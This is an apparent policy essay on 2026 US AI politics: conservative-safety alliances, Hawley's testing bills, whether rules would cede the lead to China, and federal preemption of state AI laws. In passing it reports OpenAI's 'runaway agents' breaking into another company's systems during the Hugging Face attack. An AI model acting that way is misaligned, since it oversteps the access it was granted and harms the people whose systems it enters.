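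The allies also have reasons to distrust each other. Many populists see AI safety as a project of the same secular, liberal, Californian class that runs the AI companies, and the close ties between effective altruist donors and Anthropic give some support to this view. Safety advocates worry about being associated with talk of traitors and apostates. Excerpts from *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* set off an argument about Miller's approach when they appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Many of these researchers also hope that safe AI will cure diseases and lengthen lives, an ambition Hawley compares to Gilgamesh's.

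Hawley's vote against certifying the 2020 election gave Democrats another reason to keep their distance from him. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, says he has since revived his alliances with them on technology. All his cosponsors on the testing and liability bills were Democrats.

The alliance has been most effective at blocking proposals, as when the Senate removed the pause on state AI laws in 2025. Passing a bill is harder because members have to agree on its text, whereas defeating one only requires them to agree that it is bad. A Christian conservative, a union official and a researcher at METR would each write a different bill.

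### Whether a regulator would be another elite

Free-market conservatives can use the populists' own argument against regulation. A regulator with power over the most important technology in the world would itself be a small, unelected elite, and the populists' opponents would someday control it. Hawley made part of this argument himself in 2023, when he objected to Altman's proposed AI agency.

Critics can object to several parts of his own bill. The Energy secretary, whom the president appoints, could obtain the code and weights of every leading model. Much of the testing would happen in secret. If the bill became law in 2027, the programme would run until 2034, covering all of the next president's term. Under this law written by conservatives, a progressive secretary could interpret "civil liberties" and "healthy labor markets" as grounds to test models for bias or for their effects on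 union jobs.

The populists answer first by pointing to the bill's limits. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The secretary may propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress must approve the change by joint resolution, an unusually tight restriction on an agency. These limits do not stop an official from stretching the definition of an "adverse AI incident" or delaying a test. Congress could fix much of this by deleting the words about civil liberties and labour markets and setting a deadline for each test.

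The populists also argue that a handful of executives already hold power and would keep it if government stayed out. They add that voters can remove a president but not the head of Meta or OpenAI. Hawley ended his conference speech by saying that Americans "allow no man or class of men to rule over us". That principle applies to officials as well as executives, so it better supports dividing power than giving it to either group.

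Hawley's liability bills come closer to doing that. Judges and juries all over the country would decide the cases, and an industry or political party can't easily capture a jury that disbands after its verdict. But lawsuits are a poor safeguard against a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

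## Whether regulation would hand the lead to China

At Hawley's hearing on OpenAI's runaway agents, most of his Republican colleagues talked about China. They worry that rules on American developers would let Chinese ones overtake them. Trump makes the same argument when he says "Whoever wins AI wins", but he does not always treat it as a reason to have no rules. In the same remarks, he said "we can put guardrails" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, he said he was looking at controls but did not want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

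Marc Andreessen has long made a similar argument. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes him as wanting America to win "global AI technological superiority" so that a "much darker Chinese vision" does not displace the American way of life.

The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Safety rules would slow American developers by a meaningful amount.
2. China would not slow down as well.
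3. China is close enough behind for the delay to matter.
4. The country in front would gain a lasting advantage.

Trump's own remarks somewhat weaken the claim that China is close. In the July interview he also said that America was leading "by a lot", and a large lead makes a short delay less risky. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated an earlier version of that statement half true. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, found that America had a commanding lead in chips but was only a few months ahead in models.

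### What testing and reporting cost

The best-known reply to the race argument is *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that the tests required by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals might cost each of the largest companies $25 million. Training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

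Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he thought was worth one to two years. If equal multiples of computing power take equal amounts of time to gain, a rule that raises training costs by a fraction *c* sets a developer back by

delay = log₁₀(1 + *c*) × *T*

where *T* is the time that a tenfold advantage is worth. With *c* at 2%, the delay is three to six days. If Alexander's estimate is five times too low and the true cost is 10%, the delay is two to four weeks.

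Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's facts but rejects how he measures the burden. It points out that Facebook's legal department is about 2.5% of its workforce but slows the company by far more than that. Engineers wait for approvals, and talented young researchers may prefer to work somewhere with less compliance. Rules also tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. This is a sensible objection to any estimate based only on a budget, although it doesn't supply a better number.

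There is little direct evidence on the size of this friction. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and by Amodei's account AI progress sped up drastically that summer. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing safety plans cripples a developer, though it doesn't show that the law imposed no burden.

Alexander thinks the argument about a race with China works better against laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination than against laws on frontier models. He expects China to compete mainly by putting AI into factories, schools and weapons, not by building the best model. A law that makes every hospital and small business assess its software could slow that kind of adoption in America, whereas a law on frontier models, such as one requiring tests for biological weapons risks, affects only a few very rich companies.

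### The gap in models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Many Americans thought China had closed its AI gap with the United States in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which produces what users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

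Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, The Decoder reported. The coding test also ranked models by which results people preferred, which rewards polish. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This evidence suggests that Kimi K3 was as capable as one would have expected a Chinese model to be in mid-2026, and that the alarm came from focusing on its strongest area.

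Estimates still differed that autumn. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These figures are hard to compare, because gaining a few percentage points may take no time on an easy test but a year on a hard one.

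### A testing delay set against the lead

Trump's voluntary system gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. The table compares that with longer delays and with Epoch AI's estimates of the US lead over China, which averages seven months (30 weeks) and has a minimum of four months (17 weeks). It assumes that China continues at its usual speed. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and this rate converts each delay into lost capability.

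| Delay to American models | Index points | If the lead is 30 weeks | If the lead is 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test (4 weeks) | 1.2 | America 26 weeks ahead | America 13 weeks ahead |
| Three-month test (13 weeks) | 3.5 | America 17 weeks ahead | America 4 weeks ahead |
| Six-month pause (26 weeks) | 7 | America 4 weeks ahead | China 9 weeks ahead |
| One-year pause (52 weeks) | 14 | China 22 weeks ahead | China 35 weeks ahead |

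A month of testing would leave America most of its lead even on the less favourable estimate, but pausing alone for a year would lose it on either. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels. That is longer than the whole lead, so his critics are right that America could not safely gain that time by itself at China's present speed.

The table probably overstates the harm from tests, because a company can train its next model while a test delays the release of the current one. The lead in released models then shrinks by four weeks once, and later tests don't shrink it further. But if testing occupies the people who would have built the next model, the delays add up, and two four-week delays a year would use up a 30-week lead in just under four years. The race argument therefore depends partly on whether developers may keep training during a test. It also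 gives more reason to be suspicious of Hawley's bill, which sets no deadline for testing, than of a 30-day limit.

The assumption that China would keep up its speed may also be wrong. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a better one's answers). With no new American models to learn from, Chinese companies might slow down too. If they dropped to half speed (an invented figure), they would make up six months during a one-year American pause and still be a month behind.

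*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts said this was not the only reason for the companies' progress. Making this practice, known as distillation, harder could give a country some room for safety work, and China hawks want that step anyway.

### The gap in computing power

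America's lead is much larger in the chips used to train and run the models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could be about 1% by 2028.

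Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

China has a seventh of America's chips, yet its models are only months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might compete. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil their models. Only invention could put it ahead, but companies with more chips can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Distillation might make up for a severalfold gap in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. The essay concludes that Chinese companies will probably stay fairly close to American ones without overtaking them, and that the gap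 is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

America's lead could even widen, because companies with the most chips can run the most AI systems that do research. This helps both sides of the argument, since it gives America more room to test but also means that a delay at the wrong moment could set the country back further than the table suggests.

### China's own rules

China has stricter rules than the United States about what public chatbots say, although Trump said in July that it has "virtually no controls". Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. The service must uphold "core socialist values". More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

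These rules are a kind of prior approval, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them. American conservatives would rightly hate the rules, because they exist largely to control political speech. They also exempt research that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model.

Chinese leaders talk about severe risks as well. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. None of this is a promise to slow down, and Beijing has good reason not to make one while it is behind. Opponents of an American pause can therefore still argue that China would keep racing, but China's rules contradict the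 claim that it has no controls on AI.

Alexander thinks China's leaders do not really believe in superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind. Strange Loop Canon replies that this could change quickly, because the Communist Party is good at redirecting money once it sees an opportunity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already says he believes in superintelligence. Strange Loop Canon seems right that Chinese restraint is a poor basis for policy.

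### The dispute over chip exports

David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who oppose most safety rules, have also favoured selling more advanced chips to Chinese customers. If computing power is America's main advantage, selling it to China seems counterproductive. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved buyers there, with the government taking 25% of the revenue.

The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million more chips would have multiplied that total by two and a half.

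Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large chip sales to China would reduce America's advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. Safety rules, whose effect he estimates at 2%, would reduce it from tenfold to 9.8-fold. He argues that anyone who opposes the rules because of the race with China should be far more upset about the chip sales.

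Sacks and Huang tend to judge the race by whose technology the world uses. They argue that exports help America win, because a China cut off from Nvidia will build its own chip industry and then sell to everyone else. Alexander replies that China is determined to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, and will use both. Huawei's tiny output suggests that the controls have not yet created a serious rival to Nvidia, though they have been in place for only a few years.

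The charge of inconsistency is fair against those who support the chip sales but oppose compulsory testing because it would delay frontier models. If Sacks believes that market share matters more than a lead in computing power, then a delay of a few weeks should matter less to him too. The charge does not apply to hawks who oppose both the sales and compulsory testing, because they want to protect the lead in both cases. Nor does it apply to Anthropic, which supports both export controls and testing. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

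Policy has recently moved towards the hawks' position. Chinese companies had been avoiding import restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

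### Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and said it would take years to reverse. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

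The leading American companies keep their best models closed mostly because they want to charge for them, not because of safety regulation, and Trump's testing framework exempts open models. But future rules could discourage open releases. An American company might decide not to publish a model's weights if it could be held liable for how others misuse them, while Moonshot could still publish its own from Beijing. Conservatives who want American open models have good reason to insist that any liability law address such misuse.

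Open models also limit what domestic safety rules can achieve. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its measure of capability. At the long-run rate of progress, models would take nearly seven months to gain eight points, so the gap looks smaller in months than in capability. If American testers find that a closed model can attack a power grid, people may soon be able to download a Chinese company's model with a similar ability.

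This objection to safety rules is better than the fear of losing a few weeks, because it concerns what those weeks would achieve. That depends on the danger. Four months' warning is useful against software flaws, which companies can repair, and Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview partly for that reason. It is much less useful against a biological weapon if nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in time. The objection also gives the United States a reason to seek Chinese cooperation on a few specific dangers, whoever is ahead.

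### Whether the leader would stay ahead

In the essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the winner of the AI race would gain a lasting advantage. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and fears that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it.

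Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* considers what happens if AI turns out to be no more important than electricity or cars. Thomas Edison's early success with electricity made him rich but gave America little advantage, and all developed countries now have electricity. Panickssery doubts that China would invade and topple the United States in any case.

Strange Loop Canon describes the stakes in much the same way. Losing the race would leave America like Europe if AI remains an ordinary tool, which is disappointing but survivable, but the loss would be permanent if AI becomes something like a god. So the race argument is strongest if superintelligence is possible and near. Testing also matters most in that case, because a system powerful enough to dominate China might be too powerful for its American owner to control.

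Aschenbrenner accepts this and thinks every month of lead also matters for safety, because a country in a very close race will feel forced to abandon caution. A lead is valuable partly because the country that holds it can use some of that time to be careful, and a government that refuses to give up even four weeks gets little of that benefit.

Trump says that AI will decide which country wins and that the danger of losing control of it is a hoax. Both claims can be true if AI turns out to be enormously powerful and easy to control. He has not explained why AI that powerful would be easy to control, and he needs to now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems, as they did in July.

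## States' rights and the fight over federal preemption

Trump's fear of coming second to China is also one reason he wants to stop states from regulating AI. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and argued that state overregulation was threatening investment, according to Fox News. Congress could impose a single standard through federal preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. It can set either a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and AI companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws want a ceiling.

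Conservatives have reasons to support both federal preemption and state regulation of AI. They value a national market, which the framers protected by giving Congress power over interstate commerce, partly because the states had been obstructing each other's trade. Companies that have to follow fifty sets of rules face a milder version of the same problem. Conservatives also value states' right to govern themselves, because voters can more easily hold local officials to account and a bad law in one state leaves the others free to do better. These principles conflict over AI because a developer usually sells the same model in every state.

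### The 2025 moratorium

The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use. The bill did not replace the blocked state laws with federal safety rules.

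Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules limit these bills to taxing and spending, so Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. A state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money.

Marsha Blackburn had a particular reason to object because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed at the end of June to shorten the pause to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition could cancel out the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own.

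The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the pause, but opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz and other supporters of the pause also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The Senate would not accept that version, but many of the 99 senators still wanted a single national rule.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

House Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year, according to the Center for American Progress. John Thune called the idea controversial and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". Cruz told Fox News that the White House was driving the talks. The leaders left preemption out of the bill in early December.

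Unlike a budget bill, a defence bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which meant persuading Democrats. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Andy Jung (2026) argued that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Jung was sympathetic to the effort, as he works for TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation.

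### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a few days after an attempt to include preemption in the defence bill failed. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a continuation of his January order on AI dominance. The December order relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies.

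Trump's executive order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). Its lawyers can argue that a state law conflicts with federal law or places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. The commerce argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote the main opinion. A state AI law is therefore unlikely to fail just because it raises costs for companies elsewhere.

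The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left in a $42 billion broadband programme, and directed other agencies to look for grants they could attach similar conditions to. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and courts expect Congress to make any conditions clear before a state accepts the money. A state that sued could point out that only five months earlier, the Senate had refused to tie broadband money to AI laws.

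Finally, the order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. Agencies can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given them. During Trump's first term, the FCC tried to block all state rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2019 because the FCC lacked the authority to impose it. The FCC's legal authority over AI models is less clear than its authority over broadband.

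The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither a president nor an agency can eliminate state AI laws. EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone, but an agency can displace state law with a regulation that Congress has authorized.

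The order's clearest result so far is in Colorado, which replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination soon after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, although the governor already wanted changes. Colorado is still pursuing regulation, and its attorney general proposed rules in August to carry out the new law, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

The order did not deter other states from regulating frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. The task force does not appear to have won a judgment against any of the three state laws on catastrophic risk.

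### The March 2026 framework and pressure on Republican states

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a national standard that would displace state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" but leave some authority to the states, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In the December order, the administration had already promised not to seek preemption of state laws on child safety or on states' own purchase and use of AI.

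Republicans disagreed about which burdens were undue. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that they were divided over children's safety, copyright and data centres. A Los Angeles jury had just found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Josh Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, but Representative Kat Cammack of Florida thought it less of a "bombshell" than others did.

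The White House also pressured Republican allies in individual states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Florida and Utah among the targets, and legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee faced similar pressure. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told state senate leaders that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass. In Florida, the state senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, but the house did not take it up.

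A president may lobby state legislators, who can ignore him. But the campaign against Utah's bill weakens a common argument for preemption, that it would stop California and New York from setting rules for the rest of the country. The bill came from a conservative legislator in a state that Trump won easily. A Utahn who believes in self-government could object to interference from Washington at least as much as to interference from California.

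### Federal bills that offer rules in exchange

MultiState reported that Blackburn released the first full text of a national framework in March. Its subjects included child safety, platform liability and intellectual property. In 2025 she had opposed preemption without federal protections, and her bill now proposed both.

The main proposals since then concentrate more on frontier models.

| Proposal | What it would require | State law it would displace | Where it stands |
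|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | A discussion draft; its main safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties that increase with a developer's size, plus emergency federal orders | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
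| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Reports on serious risks and plans to address them, with optional testing | Unclear in September | Not yet reintroduced on 23 September |

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Lori Trahan agreed. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, borrowed much of its wording on transparency from California's SB 53. It would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, $100 million a year and required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of passage. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

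The dispute was over the words "specifically regulating". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad. He expected courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots could count as a law on development if a company could obey it only by training its model differently.

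The draft would have overridden laws in conservative states as well as liberal ones. Bullock thought it would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly Idaho's law on chatbot safety. Trahan's office said it would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner. State lawmakers of both parties had defended their power to pass such laws in 2025, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that the new draft worried them again.

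Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting objections and then narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. They could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, apply their general laws and set rules for their own purchases. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but supported the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, an announcement from Trahan's office.

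The bill would apply to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would add duties in two steps:

- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish safety plans and have an outside auditor check each year that they complied.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether they were controlling their risks.

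Because both steps depend partly on revenue, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training before it sold anything would escape the audits.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the June draft lacked. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. This limit should appeal to the libertarians who objected when the government used export controls against Anthropic in June, although officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

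Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. One of the Republicans, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By September, Obernolte doubted that keeping the House in session for a few more weeks would help (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026).

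Thune and Amy Klobuchar want frontier developers to report serious risks and plan how to reduce them. Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that their plan was delayed because it made testing before release optional and Democrats wanted it to be compulsory. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, but Thune feared this would give the executive branch too much power. The FRONTIER Act grants the department that authority, so Republicans who agree on preemption still disagree about what to offer in exchange.

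Thune also thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and was partly reacting to the paranoia around the subject. If so, a veto is less certain than Trump's posts suggest.

Libertarians regard preemption as the main benefit of any deal on federal AI regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws. A federal law without preemption would give companies another set of rules to follow.

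### How much of a patchwork exists

Supporters of preemption often mention the thousand or more AI bills that state legislators introduce in a year. Most of these never become law, and most that do have nothing to do with severe risks. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) breaks down the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 had acted on AI in political advertising. Many of the other laws regulated very little. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, for example, and 15 funded research into its uses.

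Only California, New York and Illinois had passed comprehensive laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models by the time of the FRONTIER Act, which lists those three laws as its targets. Bullock considers their transparency provisions "substantially identical". The laws differ on deadlines, penalties and audits, but a company can generally satisfy all three by meeting the shortest reporting deadline and hiring an auditor, as Illinois will require. Obeying one of the laws doesn't seem to require breaking another, so they don't appear to conflict.

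Differences between state laws can be expensive even when the laws don't contradict each other. Suppose the first state's law costs a developer $2 million a year and each similar law adds $100,000 for extra filings. If all fifty states had such laws, the total would be $6.9 million a year, or 1.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. If each state instead required separate work costing $2 million, the total would be $100 million, or 20%. The cost depends much more on how similar the laws are than on how many states pass them, and so far the frontier laws are very similar.

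State AI laws may not stay this similar. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and about twenty states now have their own versions because Congress never passed one. Bullock expects states to pass stronger AI laws between 2027 and 2029 as the dangers become harder to deny. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from earlier technologies that the best time for Congress to act is after state laws have started to conflict but before they become entrenched. Carmakers accepted national emissions rules in the 1960s only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. Even then, Congress let California keep stricter standards, and the industry found that it could operate under both sets of rules.

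A single state can set the rules for everyone, which is a more serious problem than the number of laws. A developer won't train a separate model for California, so a strict Californian rule on training would affect Texans who had no vote on it. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's people. A conservative who believes in self-government has to consider whether a state law protects it for that state's voters at the expense of everyone else's.

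Congress has overridden a single state's law before. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a weaker national rule that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this makes sense when a state's rule is unusual, badly designed, and could become the national standard in practice. SB 53 may meet the last condition, but it is hardly unusual, since two other large states have passed similar laws and the federal bills copy its provisions. Colorado's original law was a better candidate for preemption, but the state has since replaced it.

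The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for companies that sell hiring or lending software, but states have long regulated employment and credit, and local experiments are more useful there. Frontier model development is a national business with enormous fixed costs and security risks that cross state lines. The case for a national rule is therefore strongest for frontier models, although the few state laws that cover them are already the most alike.

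### Preemption with and without a federal standard

Both kinds of preemption take power away from states. With a federal standard, Congress uses the power itself. Without one, nobody does.

Congress has rarely blocked state laws on a subject without regulating it itself, and the Supreme Court limits how it can do so. In 2018 the court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the decision to mean that Congress can bar state laws on a subject only if it also creates a federal scheme for the private companies involved, which would have been a serious problem for the 2025 moratorium. But in the same decision the court approved of a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airlines' fares and routes, because it gave airlines a federal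 right to compete. Congress might be able to word an AI moratorium as a similar right for developers.

The airline law is the best precedent for people who want no rules, since Congress decided that competition would serve passengers better than federal or state control of fares. But the law left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. Another precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, stopped states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax in its place. It cost the states revenue but did not remove any protection from physical danger. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have removed states' power to address catastrophic risks from AI before Congress had addressed them.

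A libertarian can still defend the moratorium consistently. It left general laws in place, such as those on fraud and negligence, so someone who thinks those laws are enough would lose nothing of value. A conservative who cares most about states' right to govern themselves has much less reason to accept the moratorium, but could accept a federal standard on the ground that catastrophic risk, like defence, is a national responsibility.

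A bill that promises a federal standard can also displace state law before that standard is working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the methods and qualified assessors the June draft depended on did not yet exist, whereas preemption could take effect quickly. Developers would have had up to a year to hire an auditor, a third of the three years for which the draft displaced state law. If the government had taken two years to license any auditors, there would have been no audits for two-thirds of that period, and states could not have stepped in. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

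An administration might also fail to enforce the federal rules. In her *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Trahan proposed letting state attorneys general enforce them too, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act keeps this arrangement, which is similar to the one Congress chose for food labels. States may enforce the national rule but not change it. A Texas attorney general could penalize a company that broke the federal rules, but could not write the minimum requirements for safety plans if the Commerce Department never did.

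## What Republican voters think and what the 2026 elections showed

The White House probably went against the views of most Republican voters when it opposed a Republican's AI bill in Utah. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 differ in method and wording, but in nearly all those that report results by party, most Republicans want more regulation of AI. The share is smaller than among Democrats, and most voters care more about inflation and the economy.

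### Worry about AI and support for rules

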